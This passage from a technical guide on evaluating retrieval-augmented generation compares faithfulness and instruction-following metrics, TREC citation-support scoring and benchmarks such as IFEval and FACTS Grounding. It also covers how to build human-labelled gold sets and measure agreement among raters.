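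Even one tool can compute several quantities under the same name. DeepEval can also use Jev, a separate judging model, to make the whole comparison. Jev scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the context supports every claim, whether the answer is free of claims that contradict the context, and how much of the answer is grounded in the context. The final score is the average of the three, with double weight on the first. If Jev gave 0 for the first two and 0.5 for the third, the four-claim answer would score (2 × 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.125, compared with 0.75 in the default mode.

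DataRobot scores the whole answer 1 if the context fully supports it and 0 if not. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* rates the response against the conversation history on five levels, from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". Murugaraj and colleagues count claims as Ragas does, but require names and dates to match exactly and treat a partly supported claim as a failure.

| Tool | What earns credit | Score for the four-claim answer |
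|---|---|---|
| Ragas | each supported claim | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, default | each claim that contradicts nothing | 0.75 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims not counted | each clearly supported claim | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, Jev on the whole answer | three weighted questions | about 0.13 |
| Murugaraj and colleagues | each fully supported claim, with exact names and dates | 0.50 |
| DataRobot | a fully supported answer | 0 |

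The stricter matching lowers the average score on other answers. On 100 synthetic answers, Murugaraj and colleagues report an average of 0.40 for their metric and 0.52 for Ragas, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two.

### Entailment models and trained detectors

A natural language inference (NLI) model, which the previous section used to compare answers with references, can replace the prompted general-purpose language model as the checker in the second step. It takes the context as its premise and a claim as its hypothesis. Many NLI models output three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. These correspond to the supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims in the example above, so a single run can produce both the support score and the contradiction score. Others have only two outputs. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a Google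 model that returns either "entailment" or "no entailment", which is enough for a support score but can't distinguish contradicted claims from unmentioned ones.

Some small models are trained specifically to check claims against passages. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open is a free classifier built on the T5 language model. Ragas can use it to check the claims, but still uses a larger model to split the answer into claims. HHEM-2.1-Open runs on an ordinary processor by default, so checking many answers is cheap. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024, similarly takes a document and a sentence and returns a probability that the document supports the sentence.

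Jev is a newer alternative. In DeepEval's hybrid mode, a language model extracts the claims and Jev answers one yes-or-no question about each. A claim counts as truthful if the probability of yes is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline if it is in between.

A faithfulness score based on such probabilities also depends on whether they are averaged or converted to pass/fail judgements with a cut-off, and on which cut-off is used. Suppose a detector gives the four claims probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, three claims pass and the score is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.65, two pass and the score is 0.50. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.64.

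A prompted model can generate an explanation with its verdict, which helps a reviewer who disagrees. However, a program then has to find the verdict in free text. Ispas and colleagues compared pattern matching with making the model write in a fixed format. The fixed format helped Llama 3 8B, but the other models did better with pattern matching.

NLI models work best on complete sentences, and RAG answers are often fragments. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a system's final answer followed from its preceding reasoning. They used answers from a system named Search-R1 to HotpotQA, a set of questions that need evidence from more than one document. A search for the answer's text in the reasoning passed 77% of the answers, the NLI model passed 46%, and the two checks agreed on 68% of cases. The text search is lenient because it accepts a mention in any context. But the NLI model may also have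 been too strict, because a bare name or date isn't a claim that the reasoning could entail. Rewriting the question and answer as a full sentence first, as the Ragas splitter does, should reduce that problem.

Small models can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checks each statement against the retrieved documents one by one. This can reject correct claims and accept wrong ones. Suppose one passage allows 14 days for returning opened headphones and another doubles all return periods in December. The correct claim "you have 28 days in December" fails against each passage separately, while the wrong claim "you have 14 days in December" may well pass because the first passage alone appears to support it. Checking all the passages together avoids these errors if the model can handle the length.

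### Citation support at TREC

Citations allow a narrower test, which is whether the passage that a sentence cites supports that sentence. The standard version comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides human assessors. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the method, which they applied to 45 submissions on 36 topics. Participants had to divide each answer into sentences and attach citations to each sentence. An assessor reads the sentence and the cited passage, then chooses one of three levels:

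- **Full support** (weight 1): the passage supports everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support** (weight 0.5): the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- **No support** (weight 0): the passage supports none of it.

A sentence with no citation automatically gets no support. The instructions for the language model that did the same job suggest a useful test: put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and ask whether the result is accurate. (People and GPT-4o chose the same level for 56% of the sentences that the people judged from scratch.)

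The weights produce two scores:

weighted precision = sum of weights / number of judged citations

weighted recall = sum of weights / number of sentences

Here is a headphones answer with the returns policy as passage 1:

| Sentence | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You have 14 days to return opened headphones, and postage is free [1]. | partial | 0.5 |
| Refunds take 5 working days [1]. | full | 1 |
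| Let us know if you need a label. | no citation | 0 |

Weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. Friendly closing lines like the last sentence lower recall even though they make no factual claim.

Thakur and colleagues intended precision to penalise excessive citation and recall to penalise missing citations. As applied, precision doesn't penalise excessive citation, because systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence but the budget allowed assessors to judge only the first. A system that cited one good passage followed by 19 irrelevant ones would still get full marks. If every sentence has at least one citation, precision and recall are identical.

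Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the 2025 round kept these rules. Many of its systems scored the same on precision and recall. Where the two scores differ, the gap shows how many sentences lacked citations. The submission grilllab-gpt45-gen scored 0.51 on precision and 0.31 on recall, which suggests that roughly 40% of its sentences cited nothing.

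A sentence can be faithful but get no credit for citation support, for example if it cites the first retrieved passage when its support is in the second. The middle level is also coarse, since a sentence gets 0.5 whether one or four of its five details are unsupported. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* avoids this by splitting sentences into claims and checking each claim against its own citations. Neither TREC score separates contradicted claims from invented ones, since both count as no support.

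### What a high faithfulness score can miss

Faithfulness is judged only against the retrieved passages, so it can't show whether those passages are wrong, outdated or off topic. In Bal and Puhan's experiment, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 across the five retrieval methods, and the coverage of necessary evidence ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. Faithfulness stayed between 0.89 and 0.90, so that score alone gave almost no basis for choosing a retriever.

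Answers are even harder to check when the retrieved passages conflict. Suppose the system retrieves last year's returns policy, which allows 30 days for opened headphones, and this year's, which allows 14. A rule that only requires an answer to be supported by a passage may accept either number, while a strict rule that fails any answer contradicted by a passage rejects both. To get this right, the checker would need dates on the passages and an instruction to prefer the newer one.

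Leaving things out never lowers the score and can raise it. If answer C simply dropped its sentence on refunds, its faithfulness would go from 0.50 to 1.00. The TREC results show how far apart support and completeness can be. For the 2025 round, assessors also worked with lists of "nuggets", which are pieces of information that a good answer might contain, and marked some as vital. They then recorded the share of vital nuggets that each answer fully covered. Upadhyay and colleagues give both scores, from human assessors, for 20 submissions:

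| Submission | Citation support (weighted recall) | Vital nuggets covered |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 (highest) | 0.06 (lowest) |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 (highest) |

Across all 20, the rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.05, so how well a system supported its sentences was almost no guide to how much of the necessary information it included. The two scores cover slightly different sets of questions (17 and 22), but that can hardly explain a gap as wide as the one in the first row. Assessors looked only at the first citation for each sentence, so Kun-Third's low support score doesn't mean that it invented most of its content.

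Evasive answers can also score well for faithfulness. Murugaraj and colleagues describe a system that was asked whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. It replied "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". Ragas gave this answer 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.0 for relevance to the question, while Murugaraj and colleagues' stricter metric gave it 0.0 for faithfulness. Reporting relevance alongside faithfulness would have revealed the problem.

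It is better to leave abstentions out of the average and count them separately. A splitter may find no claims about returns in "The passages don't give a return period", and the formula then divides zero by zero. It may instead extract one claim about the passages, and the checker then has to decide whether a passage can support a statement about what is missing from it. Depending on the software, the same reply could get a score of 0, a score of 1 or no score.

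The definition of context itself becomes unclear when a system searches several times before it answers. Zhou and colleagues studied models that alternate between written reasoning and searches, and they divide faithfulness into three checks:

- whether each search follows from the reasoning before it;
- whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search found;
- whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

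Results were weakest on the second check, which tests whether the reasoning uses the retrieved text properly. On HotpotQA, a language model judged that Search-R1's reasoning did so only 56% of the time. Right answers didn't guarantee good use of the evidence. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 and another system, DeSA-7B, had similar exact-match scores (0.480 and 0.468) but scored 0.685 and 0.255 on the second check. An evaluator who compared only the final answer with the last piece of reasoning would miss this difference, because an answer can follow from reasoning that ignored the passages.

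Even a check against the passages depends on which searches it includes. Suppose a customer bought headphones at the shop's outlet. The first search finds the general 14-day rule, and the second finds that outlet purchases have only 7 days. The answer "14 days" has support in the full set of passages but not in the results of the second search. Because many answers combine facts from several searches, it is usually better to check against the full set than against the last search alone, with an instruction that specific rules override general ones.

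For conversations, DeepEval checks each claim against the passages retrieved within a window of turns. Strands Agents uses the conversation history instead. If that history includes the assistant's own replies, an invented figure in the first reply can count as support for the same figure in the second. Leaving the assistant's earlier replies out of the context prevents this.

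## Checking whether the answer follows its instructions

Suppose the shop's system answers the headphones question with "Our policy sets a time limit for returning opened headphones [1]." The context supports this sentence, so its faithfulness is 1.00. The answer stays under two sentences, draws only on the passages and cites its source, so it obeys all three of the shop's rules. But it doesn't tell the customer how long they have. A grader therefore needs to check faithfulness, whether the answer obeys the operator's rules, and whether it does what the user asked.

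### Rules that code can check

A short program can check length, format, required citations and forbidden words. Tone, scope and the decision to ask for clarification need a person or an LLM discriminator. Many rules need both:

| Rule | What code can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Write at most two sentences | the number of sentences | almost nothing |
| Cite the passage | whether a citation is present and points to a retrieved passage | whether that passage supports the sentence |
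| Never write "guarantee" | whether the word occurs | whether the answer promises the same thing in other words |
| Ask one clarifying question if the request is unclear | the number of questions | whether the request was unclear |
| Use only the passages | very little | whether the passages support each claim |
| Be friendly | very little | the tone |

In their EnterpriseRAG benchmark, Miao and colleagues use code to check structural rules and a language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to check behavioural ones. Code takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can be wrong. For example, a crude sentence counter counts two sentences in "Refunds take approx. 5 working days." because of the full stop after "approx".

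The instruction "use only the passages" overlaps with faithfulness, so an evaluator can reuse the faithfulness verdicts to check it. Combining the faithfulness and instruction-adherence scores into one composite would then count the same mistake twice.

### The share of rules and the share of answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the rules, with one requirement per line. "At most four sentences and 100 words" is two rules.
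2. Drop any rule that doesn't apply to this question.
3. Check each remaining rule.
4. Report the share of rules obeyed and the share of answers that obey every rule.

Answer A was "You have 14 days to return opened headphones." Suppose the shop has added two conditional rules to its original three:

| Rule | Checked by | Verdict on answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | discriminator | obeyed |
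| Write at most two sentences | code | obeyed |
| Cite the passage | code | broken |
| If the passages don't give the answer, say so | discriminator | doesn't apply |
| Number the steps of any procedure | code | doesn't apply |

Answer A obeys two of the three rules that apply, so it scores 0.67 and fails the all-rules test. If the grader counted the last two rules, which don't apply, as obeyed, the score would rise to 4 of 5, or 0.80. With a long list of irrelevant rules, any answer could score close to 1.

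The grader should use the question and the retrieved passages, not the answer, to decide which rules apply. Suppose a customer asks about returning gift cards, which the passages don't mention, and the model invents a 30-day limit. A grader looking only at the answer sees no sign that information was missing, and may conclude that the rule for missing information doesn't apply, even though the model broke it.

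The two rates can move by very different amounts. Under the shop's original three rules, answers A, B and C passed five of nine rule checks (56%), and none obeyed all three rules. If each had included a citation, they would have passed 89% of the checks, and two of the three answers (67%) would have obeyed every rule. One of those two is answer B, which gives the wrong return period.

More rules make a perfect score less likely, as more claims do for faithfulness. EnterpriseRAG averages 8.4 rules per query. The table compares what independent failures would produce at that number with what Miao and colleagues observed on questions with noisy retrieval:

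| Model | Rules obeyed | All rules obeyed, if failures were independent | All rules obeyed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.8% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 9.4% | 12.3% |

The 57-point gap in the first row is about what one would expect from a model that breaks one rule in six and has eight to follow. Every model in the table follows all its rules slightly more often than it would if its failures were independent. Miao and colleagues call the gap a "compositional bottleneck" and suggest that combining rules is an ability that emerges in large models, but the low all-rules rate is not evidence of a separate weakness. It still matters to an operator who needs every rule obeyed.

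### IFEval and its successors

Checking instructions with code became standard with IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark, which has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or an answer entirely in JSON (a structured data format). GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, and it followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. The two figures are close because each prompt started from only one to three instructions.

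Those figures use strict matching, which can fail an answer for trivial reasons. If the prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting symbols break the match. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which passes an answer if any of eight versions of it passes. The versions cover every combination of keeping or removing the bold and italic markers, the first line and the last line. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's scores to 85.4% and 79.3%, but it can also pass answers that break a rule, since deleting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

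IFEval is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report that even some models with two billion parameters score above 80%, and argue that developers have overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new instruction types, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% when IFBench came out in July 2025. Those models are now old, but the test is still in use, and Artificial Analysis lists it in *All evaluations* among the benchmarks it runs.

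Other successors use different types of checks. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes MulDimIF, which has 1,200 code-checked items at four levels of difficulty, and InfoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 questions. FollowBench adds rules on style and situation that code can't check, so it needs a discriminator. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as that discriminator.

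These benchmarks test general instruction following but barely measure whether models follow rules for handling evidence, which matter most in RAG. EnterpriseRAG tests those rules on 13 models from 2025. When the documents lacked the necessary information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer only 42.7% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was best at recognising contradictions between documents, catching 44.3% of them, while GPT-4.1 caught 18.5%.

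All 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts when the instructions told them how to handle conflicts and other problems with the evidence, but only two became significantly better at declining to answer when evidence was missing. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas a model has to infer that evidence is missing. They compared questions that had such rules with different questions that didn't, rather than adding the rules at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

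### The Instruction Gap

*The Instruction Gap* tests a complete RAG pipeline with instructions like those companies write. Tripathi and colleagues gave each model one of five roles, such as IT support agent or teacher's support agent, along with a query and retrieved snippets. The IT agent must refuse unrelated requests with a fixed sentence, avoid unexplained jargon, and follow a set pattern that starts with an empathetic acknowledgement and ends with a follow-up question.

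Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each answer. It was prompted to identify the rules, ignore those irrelevant to the query and list each violation with a reason. Violations could concern scope, format, tone or procedure. A separate prompt was used to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

| Model | Violations in 600 answers | Violations per answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 660 | 1.10 | 88% |
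| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.22 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.30 | 87% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 1.35 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 1.77 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 1.87 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.22 | 76% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash broke twice as many rules as GPT-5 on the same queries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had many more violations than GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, which ran without extended reasoning. This contradicts Tripathi and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models consistently follow instructions better. In the cleanest comparison, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode cut violations by 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094.

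A total count of violations isn't enough to calculate either of the two rates. The grader listed only broken rules, so the number of rules that applied is unknown. The average of 1.10 violations also doesn't show how many answers had none, because most answers could have one minor fault or a minority could have several. Asking the grader for a verdict on every applicable rule would have solved both problems with little extra work.

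The published grading prompt also refers to four inputs but lists only three: the instructions, the query and the answer. If the grader didn't receive the snippets, it could not check whether answers used only information from them, as the rules required. The count would then mostly reflect format, tone and procedure, and unsupported content would be left to the separate correctness prompt. Tripathi and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4 showed strong alignment with human evaluators but give no agreement figure. The model also graded its own answers, which is a problem with the choice of discriminator.

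### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

The vague headphones answer at the start of this section broke none of the shop's written rules. A grader can catch it only by treating the user's request as a requirement too. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of long answers about a supplied document, separately checks whether each answer meets the user's request.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the benchmark in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Three discriminators (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first judge whether the response adequately addresses the request. If all three judge that it doesn't, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate. Each discriminator then judges whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the final score averages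 their verdicts.

The eligibility check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points, which was enough to change the leader. Gemini 1.5 Flash was ahead of an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash on grounding alone, 85.8% to 85.6%, but fell behind, 82.9% to 83.6%, once evasive answers counted as failures. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

The check probably missed most evasive answers. On 450 human-labelled responses, the three discriminators were right 67% to 70% of the time. Their published error rates imply that two thirds of the responses belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would have scored 67%. If the smaller class is the ineligible one, which would fit the small number of disqualifications, Claude caught 37% of ineligible responses and GPT-4o caught 19%. The panel could then have caught at most 19%, because all three discriminators had to agree.

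Eligibility is also much narrower than instruction adherence. The system instructions in one FACTS prompt require headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. The discriminators' eligibility prompts included the user's request but not these instructions, so a helpful answer with four bullet points could be judged eligible. A team that uses this design still needs to check separately whether answers follow the operator's rules.

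Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for version 2 but replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the grading prompt. These are some of their results from December 2025, with margins of two to three points:

| Model | Grounding score, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
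| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported GPT-5.2 in the lead with 76.2%.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* gives 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently as graded by the old panel. The prompts are the same, so stricter grading probably explains most of the drop of about 14 points.

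The new panel may limit how high a system can score. In the test against human ratings, GPT-5 passed 73% of the answers that people had judged grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%. At those rates, a system whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%. The rates could be higher for clearly written answers, but a score in the mid-seventies doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of a model's answers contain unsupported claims.

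### When instructions conflict

Benchmark designers usually remove contradictory instructions. Zhou and colleagues filtered out IFEval prompts with conflicting demands, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and Miao and colleagues also removed internal contradictions. High scores on either test are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles conflicting instructions.

Real prompts can contain conflicting instructions. The IT agent in *The Instruction Gap* must answer out-of-scope requests with "Sorry, I can't help you with that," but the general prompt that follows gives a different default reply for the same situation, so no answer can follow both. If a fifth of a team's test questions were out of scope, no model could follow every instruction on more than 80% of the questions.

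Another role requires plain HTML, while the general prompt requires JSON. A model can satisfy both by putting HTML inside the JSON, but the example output in the prompt contains ordinary text. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to produce HTML because of diluted attention, but the models may instead have copied the example.

Instructions can also conflict with the evidence. Suppose the shop's prompt includes "always give the customer a definite return period", but the passages contain two different periods and nothing to show which is current. To follow the instruction, the model has to pick one. "Use only the passages" can also create a conflict, when a passage is out of date and the model has learned newer information in training. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues say that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even when that knowledge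 contradicts the text. That makes sense for a test of grounding, but a shop might prefer the model to warn that the passage is out of date.

Operators should settle such cases before grading, by rewriting the prompt or stating which rule takes priority. The shop could sensibly rank rules about evidence above rules about format, so that an answer may use a third sentence if it needs one to report a conflict. The grader can then drop the overridden rule for that question, as it would any other rule that doesn't apply.

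### Implied rules and disagreement between graders

Tripathi and colleagues told their grader to look for implicit rules as well as explicit ones, including any implied by "common practice". Graders can reasonably differ on which rules are implied. One might decide that a shop assistant should mention the 30-day period for unopened headphones, and then answer A obeys two of four rules instead of two of three. Another might fail "14 days [1]." for being curt, although the shop never asked for a friendly tone. A grader that finds more implied rules will usually report more violations, even when the answers are no worse.

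Graders disagree even when the rules are explicit. In EnterpriseRAG's test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.93 on whether an answer recognised a conflict, but only 0.68 on whether it obeyed every rule. Miao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to borderline formatting. An all-rules verdict is also more fragile, because disagreement about any one rule can reverse it.

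Miao and colleagues also had three discriminators grade the same four models. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4o both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro third for the share of rules obeyed, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking ranked it first. The average rank correlation between the discriminators was 0.60, which only weakly supports the paper's description of the rankings as consistent. The three gave nearly identical scores on conflicts and missing information.

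Giving every grader the same fixed list of rules removes one source of disagreement. To write the list, the operator can read a sample of answers and note every implied rule it cares about. If friendliness matters, the list should describe it in terms a grader can apply, such as "greets the customer or thanks them for the question". If a new rule comes up during grading, the operator should add it to the next version of the list and have the earlier answers regraded, because otherwise the later answers face a stricter test.

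## Collecting human ratings and comparing metrics with them

Graders that apply the same rules can agree with each other and all be wrong, so evaluators also test them against a gold set of answers labeled by people. These labelers make mistakes too, so the test result depends on how the team chose the answers and how carefully the labelers read them.

### Building a gold set

The procedure has six steps:

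1. Draw a random sample of real questions, with the passages and answers that the system produced for them.
2. Add borderline cases and known failures, and record which items came from the random sample.
3. Write a guideline, try it on about 20 items and revise it.
4. Have two people label every item independently, without seeing the metric's verdict or the name of the system.
5. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.
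6. Settle the differences by discussion or with a third person, and keep the original labels too.

Testing on synthetic queries can favor the wrong system. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a RAG system for an encyclopedia whose users mostly type short queries. Only 21% of real queries were well formed, and 40% were keywords. One pipeline always used a language model to draft a hypothetical passage to search with, while another ran an ordinary search first and used a language model only if that found nothing. On a five-point scale, the search-first pipeline scored 0.14 higher on real queries but 0.14 lower on synthetic keyword queries.

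Borderline cases show where labels become unreliable. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies when a system should ask for clarification. Two of its authors labelled 80 questions as clear or ambiguous. They disagreed on four, all from a group of 20 clear questions selected as hard, and kappa was 0.875. Without that group they would have agreed on every question, but kappa would have measured agreement only on easy cases.

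A random sample often contains too few failures to test a metric well. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, 200 random answers include about 10. A metric that catches 8 of those 10 could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Extra failures can come from user complaints, questions the documents don't cover, or answers several unrelated metrics reject. If they all come from the metric under test, the gold set will contain only the kinds of failure that metric already finds.

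Adding failures to a gold set can inflate some figures, such as the share of a metric's rejections that are right. Suppose a gold set has 100 faithful and 50 unfaithful answers, and a metric rejects 10 of the faithful ones and 40 of the unfaithful ones. In the gold set, 80% of its rejections are right. In 1,000 real answers with 50 failures, the same error rates would produce 95 false alarms and 40 correct rejections, so only 30% would be right. Estimating how common failures are in real answers requires the random part of the gold set.

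According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), most studies use three to five annotators, and researchers typically write guidelines with worked examples for each rating level and pilot them on a small subset. For the shop's returns assistant, the guidelines should cover whether "within ten days" counts as supported by "5 working days", whether a friendly closing line needs support, and how to label an abstention. Raters should also be told to ignore what they already know about the subject.

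Raters tend to agree with a model's label more often when they can see it. At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues had assessors label some sentences from scratch and others after seeing GPT-4o's label. The assessors matched GPT-4o on 56% of the first set and 72% of the second. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, was 0.33 for the first set and 0.57 for the second. The two sets covered different topics, which may explain part of the difference, but labels from raters who have seen a model's output are a poor test of that model.

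### Human agreement as a ceiling

Agreement between raters sets a practical limit on how closely any metric can match their judgments. If two careful readers agree on 82% of answers, a metric that agrees with each of them on 80% is doing about as well as another person would, and the gold set can't measure much further improvement.

The ceiling isn't a strict limit, though. Suppose each rater gives the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

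0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If raters are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, a perfect metric would agree with each rater 90% of the time and with the majority of three about 97% of the time. A metric can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, and such a result is no cause for suspicion.

In *Cited but Unused* (2026), three annotators judged whether the disputed fact in each of 120 answers came from the retrieved passages or from the model's own memory. Kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. The automatic labels agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.64 against individual annotators and 0.66 against the majority.

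The ceiling also depends on the question raters are asked. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Alpha was 0.93 for matching references to passages and 0.76 for whether a passage supported a statement, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was factually correct. A metric whose agreement with raters was 0.5 would be near the ceiling on factual correctness and far below it on passage support. The passage-support figure counts partial support as support, which removes one of the harder distinctions.

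*ragR*'s faithfulness scores agreed with two annotators almost as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. The scores matched the annotators' on 90% to 93% of items in three experiments. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that stays high when nearly every item passes, was within 0.07 of the AC1 between the two annotators.

### Labelling claims, sentences or whole answers

An answer might read, "You can return opened headphones within 14 days and unopened ones within 30. Refunds take ten working days." The policy supports both return periods but not the refund time.

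| What people label | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | supported, supported, unsupported | 0.67 |
| Sentences | supported, unsupported | 0.50 |
| Whole answer, every claim must hold | unfaithful | 0 |
| Whole answer, general impression | depends on the rater | 0 or 1 |

Claim labels show exactly where people and the metric differ. Both raters need the same list of claims, or they will disagree about the splitting as well as the support. Claims from one answer also tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of claims from separate answers. If people label n claims, with m per answer and a correlation of ρ between claims in the same answer, the effective number is roughly

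n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 claims from 60 answers, with ρ = 0.3, that is 300 / 2.2, or about 136.

Raters can label sentences faster than individual claims, but sentence labels often need a middle level for partial support, which raters apply inconsistently. Labeling the whole answer is fastest and can cover faults that no single claim contains, such as a missing warning. It is less suitable for faithfulness because raters may pass an answer that is mostly right.

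Many summarisation benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they record just one label for the whole text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this strict rule. They used five open-weight language models to judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0, while the mean gives it partial credit, 0.67. If the human labels followed the strict rule and the models judged accurately, the minimum should match the labels better than the mean.

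The mean matched the labels better than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the mean's correlation with the HaluEval labels was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the minimum.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. One false alarm from a model reduces the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues address this by proving that the test still works if the models' error rates are low enough, and by checking those rates by hand. However, the labels in HaluEval reflect whether a summary is an original reference or a deliberately altered version, not a rater's overall impression. On AggreFact-Other, the other benchmark with a uniform result, only one of 25 summaries whose sentences were labelled by hand mixed supported and unsupported sentences, so averaging is unlikely to explain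 many wrong labels there.

Rereading the texts gave more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled "faithful", and an annotator confirmed that 61 were unsupported. People also missed unsupported claims when they labelled each sentence separately. In two datasets labelled this way, all five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9% and 9.8% of the sentences that people had passed. The annotator checked 10 of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an unsupported claim in 4 and 5 of them, respectively. That suggests about 5% of the passed sentences contained an unsupported claim, though 20 checks allow only a rough estimate.

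Raters who label a whole answer may average over its claims or overlook some of them. In either case, a lenient metric can agree with their labels better than a strict one. It is safer to have raters label each claim and then calculate the answer's label with a stated rule.

### Agreement across systems and across single answers

A metric can misjudge many individual answers and still rank systems well. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o rated support much higher than the human assessors did. Of the sentences that people labelled "no support" from scratch, GPT-4o labelled 40% "no support", 44% "partial support" and 17% "full support". Yet Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking of the 45 submissions and the assessors' ranking was above 0.79. Each submission's score averaged many judgements, so random errors largely cancelled out, and scoring every submission higher didn't change their order.

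Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2025 round when they compared human support labels with those of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 17 topics. Agreement was strong when they averaged each system's scores over all topics, but noisier within single topics. In a separate task, rating passage relevance on a five-level scale, the best automatic labels matched human labels only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

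The choice between system-level and answer-level agreement depends on what the metric is for. A team that wants to block unfaithful answers before customers see them needs agreement on single answers. A team choosing between two versions of its system can tolerate more random error, but only if the metric is not biased toward one version. GPT-OSS 120B gave all 55 TREC systems in the human results a higher weighted recall than people did, but the margin varied by system, from about 0.02 to 0.31. One system, lg_nt_q4d12l3_c, scored 0.48 with human ratings and 0.79 with GPT-OSS 120B, and moved from 17th place to 6th.

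Correlations across systems also look better when the systems differ widely in quality. The TREC 2025 systems had human scores from 0.03 to 0.84, and almost any sensible metric can separate those extremes. Most teams need to compare versions that are much closer in quality.

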